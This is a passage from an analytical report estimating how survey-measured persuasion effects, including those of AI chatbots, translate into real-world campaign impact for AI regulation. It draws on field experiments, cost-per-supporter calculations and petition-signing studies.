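The experts' answers already include one day of fading. Multiplying them by a retention figure measured from the end of the video would count that day's fading twice. The calculation should use the share of the day-one effect that remains on day t, R(t)/R(1). On the power curve that roughly fits the political chatbot studies, 79% of an effect remains after one day and 31% after 30 days, so the figure for day 30 is 0.31/0.79, or 39%.

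### What one more supporter costs

Chen and colleagues used the expert survey to compare the cost of persuading people with ads and with chatbots. They took the video's effect after about a month as 5 points and multiplied it by 1%, the lowest expert answer. That gives 0.05 points, or one extra supporter for every 2,000 viewers. Political practitioners told them that a thousand views had recently cost about $50, or 5 cents each, so

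cost per extra supporter = $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100

They chose the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion, but this choice determines the result.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Effect per viewer after a month (points) | Cost per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest answer) | 0.05 | $100 |
| 14% (median answer) | 0.7 | about $7 |
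| 60% (highest answer) | 3 | about $1.70 |

The $100 figure also depends on the price of a view. At Google's own prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, it would fall to between $5 and $16.

A chatbot campaign has to get people to start a conversation, and few do. Chen and colleagues' unpaid invitation on Meta's platforms reached 14,523 accounts and produced 55 conversations in which the person said anything. When they offered $1, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad (under 1%) said at least two things to the chatbot. They estimated that each extra supporter cost $74 without payment, $53 with the $1 offer and $48 through Prolific.

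The comparison assumes that the chatbot keeps 100% of its survey effect in ordinary life and the ad keeps 1%. Under the experts' median answer, the ad would be several times cheaper than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues call the comparison a bounding exercise and acknowledge that it may make chatbots look more cost-effective than they are, so it does not show that a campaign would get more for its money from chatbots.

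Newer chatbots may be more persuasive, but the evidence is less clear than it looks. In their 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots immediately raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad. In the second experiment of their 2025 paper, an older chatbot also raised support by 20.3 points, but the ad raised it by 19.1. The chatbots' larger lead on this issue comes from a lower estimate for the ad.

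### An example for AI regulation

Suppose a one-minute video raises the share of viewers who support licensing powerful AI systems by 10 percentage points in a survey. This is plausible because the 30- to 60-second campaign ads in Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper had immediate effects of 10 to 19 points on three issues. The table shows estimates of how much of this effect a campaign would have 30 days after people see the video.

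| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points | Assumption |
| Share of the public reached | 5% | 16% | 50% | Assumption, with the middle value based on a YouTube estimate |
| Share that survives ordinary attention, after one day | 1% | 14% | 60% | Expert judgments |
| Share of the day-one effect left on day 30 | 18% | 50% | 70% | Follow-up studies, with an assumed loss on the first day |
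| **Campaign effect on day 30** | **0.0009 points** | **0.11 points** | **2.1 points** | Calculation |

For the middle column, the calculation is

10 × 0.16 × 0.14 × 0.50 ≈ 0.11 points

Chen and colleagues quote YouTube's estimate that a month of ads could reach 42 million people, which is 16% of the roughly 260 million American adults. The low retention figure comes from the power curve for television ads in the 2000 election. The middle and high figures are based on the 40% and 57% of the effect that remained about a month after political chatbot conversations. We divided these by 0.79 to exclude the first day's loss, then rounded them.

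In an electorate of one million, the campaign would gain about nine supporters in the low case, 1,100 in the middle case and 21,000 in the high case. In the middle case, the campaign could decide a referendum only if the two sides finished within about 0.2 percentage points of each other.

Most of the uncertainty comes from attention. With the other inputs held at their middle values, raising the attention share from 1% to 60% raises the result from 0.008 to 0.48 points. Raising reach from 5% to 50% raises it from 0.035 to 0.35, and raising retention from 18% to 70% raises it only from 0.04 to 0.16. A campaign with money for one study would therefore learn more from testing its video on people who come across it in ordinary life than from adding another follow-up wave to a paid survey.

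The low and high columns are less likely than they look, because each requires three inputs to be extreme at once. The inputs also depend on each other. For example, a long video that explains an argument may persuade each viewer more and last longer, but fewer people will watch it to the end. The calculation also assumes that the people an ad reaches respond like survey participants, but an ad about AI may mostly reach people who already care about the subject.

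### Evidence from real campaigns

Field experiments offer a check on survey effects because they measure how much of a message's effect remains after ordinary attention and fading. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits and ads. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine studies with a national canvassing organisation.

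| Type of contact | Effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, within two months of the vote | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

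Close to a general election, campaign contact persuaded about one voter in 800, which Kalla and Broockman treat as zero. That estimate comes mostly from earlier experiments. When they added their own studies of home visits, the estimate for personal contact was 0.58 points, and its confidence interval also included zero.

Where possible, they estimated effects among people the campaign reached. Without the reach factor, the comparable figure in the AI example is 10 × 0.14 × 0.50, or 0.7 points. This is larger than the general-election estimate and much smaller than the one for ballot measures.

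Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that party labels tell most voters how to vote, and that by election day people have already absorbed all the other information they are going to. Ballot measures and primaries lack this cue. A referendum on AI regulation would resemble a ballot measure as long as the parties had not taken clear sides. A message that reached 16% of voters and had the average ballot-measure effect would raise support by about 0.5 points. However, 12 of the 23 ballot-measure estimates come from one set of mail experiments. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clear, although the interval for the average primary effect includes zero.

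Their evidence that effects fade fits the rest of the persuasion literature, but it is limited. Canvassers in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points in late August and early September 2016, but by election day the effect was −0.2 points. The same canvass had no detectable effect on the presidential race, even initially, and an earlier Ohio canvass had no detectable effect on the Senate race. Chance may therefore have exaggerated both the initial 6-point effect and its decline. In a Philadelphia primary, where the candidates shared a party, canvassing had an effect of 11 points after a week and about 9 points in the last week of the campaign. The later estimate has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so this isn't strong evidence that effects last either.

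### Objections to the near-zero finding

Searches found no scholarly rebuttal of Kalla and Broockman's paper. Pack's *Does political campaigning make a difference to election results*, a post on a blog about campaigning, cites British studies that found that campaigning in individual constituencies had an effect, for example by comparing activity and spending. Those comparisons include the combined effect of many contacts, which is closer to what a campaign wants to know. But parties campaign hardest where they expect a close race or have many volunteers, so the British results may partly reflect where the parties chose to work. Pack also calls Kalla and Broockman's paper a useful warning about how easily a little analysis can mislead.

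Cancellation between opposing campaigns doesn't explain the American results, because opponents did not know who was in the control group and could not aim their replies only at the people who had received a message. Saturation is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most voters in the canvassing studies had received no other persuasive visit, and contact seemed to work in ballot-measure races that were just as competitive.

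Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that campaigns can sometimes find persuadable voters. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the canvassing organisation used early experiments to decide whom to visit. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting. Kalla and Broockman caution in the longer paper that results like this could be flukes, and the follow-up comparison was not fully randomized. Still, a campaign about AI risk could copy the method by testing its message on a small random sample before paying to reach everyone.

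The more serious limitation is that most of these experiments measured the effect of only one extra contact. Many small effects could add up to one that matters, and Kalla and Broockman suggest randomizing whole campaign strategies between districts to test this.

### Repeated messages

A simple model shows how much repetition could add. Suppose each message raises support by e points among the people who see it, and a share q of any existing effect remains when the next message arrives. Right after the second message, the total is e + eq. After n messages it is

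e(1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹) = e(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

As n grows, qⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches a ceiling of

e/(1 − q)

At the ceiling, each new message only replaces what has faded since the last one. With e = 5 and q = 0.5, the ceiling is 10 points. The effect falls from 10 points to 5 between messages, and each new message raises it back to 10. If the messages stop, the effect halves with every interval.

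This result depends on every message adding the same amount, however many the person has already seen. The table compares it with the result when each message is half as effective as the one before.

| Messages so far | Equal effects (points) | Each message half as effective (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 0.9 |

In the last column, the total never exceeds the effect of a single message. Later messages delay the decline for a while, but then they add too little to prevent it.

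The equal-effects assumption also gives unrealistic answers when messages are close together. If effects halve every ten days, q is 0.62 for weekly messages and 0.93 for daily ones, so the ceiling rises from 13 points to about 75. No campaign could plausibly raise support for AI regulation by 75 points just by showing its video every day. The experiments on repetition do not show how quickly the returns fall, because the two-dose marijuana experiment was too noisy and the three-message climate experiment found longer-lasting effects but not larger ones.

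The formula uses the effect of a message in ordinary life, not the 10 points from the survey. In the middle AI example, one viewing has an effect of 10 × 0.14, or 1.4 points, a day later. If q = 0.5 and every message has the same effect, repetition could raise this to 2.8 points among viewers. If 16% of people see every message, the average effect across the public could be about 0.45 points, four times the single-exposure estimate for day 30. Repetition doubles the estimate, and measuring soon after the last message doubles it again.

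### A month of different news

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a much larger dose in September 2020, when they paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN, whose coverage was much more critical of Donald Trump. According to News Literacy Matters' *Can Changing Your Media Diet Change Your Attitudes* (2022), viewers earned $15 an hour for up to seven hours a week and took quizzes to show they had paid attention. Wonkette's *New Study* reports a sample of 763 people, 304 of them in the CNN group. The Journal of Politics published the experiment in 2025, according to PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*.

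People in the CNN group changed their minds on several subjects that the two channels covered differently. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the Channel* reports that they were 6 points more likely than the control group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. The Columbia Journalism Review mentions shifts of 10 to 13 points on more specific claims, such as that many more police officers would get shot if Joe Biden won. Party loyalty and broader attitudes to race, climate change and policing did not change.

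This is good evidence that sustained exposure can move committed partisans, whom single messages often leave unmoved. It is weaker evidence that effects keep adding up. The CNN group could watch about 28 hours in four weeks, yet its opinions shifted less than survey participants' did after a three-minute immigration video. The questions and participants differed, so the comparison is rough, but 28 hours of television clearly did not have hundreds of times the effect of one short video.

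Most viewers went back to Fox when the payments stopped. Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive but many of the effects seemed to have dissipated. Forgetting could explain this, and so could Fox's daily repetition of the opposing case. An AI campaign would probably face both problems when its advertising ended. It also could not afford to copy the experiment, since a full month of viewing cost up to $420 per person.

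### What individual experiments leave out

People who see a message may talk about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to mobilize the public on AI risk, discusses this and cites research going back to the 1940s that found personal contact with local opinion leaders to be a key influence on voters. If every point of persuasion leads to another 0.2 points among friends and family, and they pass on a fifth of that in turn, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 times the original effect. The 0.2 is an assumption, and friends may also argue someone out of a new opinion. Survey experiments usually recruit people who don't know each other, so they don't measure either effect.

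A campaign can also influence politicians and journalists without changing the average voter's mind. A minister who takes up a proposal can change the law directly, and a newspaper that covers a campaign can reach people who never saw its ads. Kalla and Broockman leave out media coverage and changes in candidates' positions. The CNN experiment was also poorly suited to measuring elite behaviour or what other media cover, according to a passage from its paper quoted by Truth or Fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a count of nearly 300 American interest groups credited with a measurable policy outcome since 1945. This shows that advocacy can succeed, but not how often it fails, because the count includes only successes.

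Timing is easier to include in the calculation. In the middle AI example, showing the video the day before a vote instead of a month before doubles the effect from 0.11 to 0.22 points. With the low retention figure, it would increase the effect more than fivefold. All the ballot-measure experiments took place close to the vote, and their average effect was positive. In general elections, however, late contact did not work even when researchers measured its effect immediately. If AI becomes a party issue, a campaign that saves its money for the last week may reach most voters after they have decided.

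### Changing minds and getting people to act

Support for regulation matters more to politicians when people act on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same messages that change attitudes also lead people to act. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots asked people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group chatted about something non-political. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and completed the form.

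The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, they also raised the average donation to the group behind the petition by 8 pence. The effects on signing are large, given that only about 3% of participants in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues followed through on a petition, though no chatbot was urging them to sign.

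Hackenburg and colleagues then compared versions of the chatbot and found that the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

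These correlations are across versions of a message rather than individual people, and there were few versions. By a rough calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. Noise in the estimated effects also pulls the correlations towards zero. The experiments therefore found no evidence of a link, but they can't rule out a fairly strong one.

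In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy but increased signing the least. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Exploratory analyses suggest this is because attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did. An AI campaign might therefore need one message that explains the risk to people who are unsure and another that asks existing supporters to do something specific.

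Fading also matters less for actions that people take immediately, because a signature still counts a month later even if the person has lost enthusiasm. A campaign can therefore ask people to sign a petition or write to a politician as soon as they finish watching, though it can't collect most votes that way. The petition results came from paid participants taking a fairly easy action, so they are weak evidence of how many people would attend a meeting or keep volunteering for months.

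### Whether extinction messages mobilize people

Trippenbach and colleagues claim that warnings about extinction "have not produced sustained mobilization", and they recommend talking about jobs and children instead. If they are right, a campaign about extinction could fail because of its subject, even if it did everything else well. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which surveys public opinion to find people who might act on AI risks.

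They are probably right that no mass movement against AI extinction risk existed in November 2025, when they published. Their evidence that extinction messages are the reason is much weaker. Part of it is Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low despite public statements and summits, while news about suicides linked to chatbots coincided with more searches for AI regulation. Search data can show what people are curious about, but someone can support a law without searching for it. The authors acknowledge that search trends do not necessarily predict sustained mobilization and recommend looking at donations and membership instead.

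They also had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. But this method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six work. The survey had no control group, no measure of actual actions and no follow-up, so it can't show whether a message mobilizes people, let alone for how long.

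Chen and colleagues also cite research in which ratings of a message's persuasiveness rarely matched its measured effect. In the focus groups, participants cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it to political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The top-ranked theme may therefore be no better than the others at producing action.

The psychological explanation from Trippenbach and colleagues is plausible. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive and that extinction feels remote from everyday life, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI risk. The frightening article in Johanna's experiment succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people reject such warnings, but its success does not show that fear leads to lasting action.

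In a direct test, researchers would randomly give people a message about extinction, a message about jobs or no message, and offer all three groups the same petition for AI regulation. They could count completed signatures that day and invite everyone to take another action a month later. They would need to keep the request identical across groups, because Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that how a message asks for action can matter as much as what it says about the issue.
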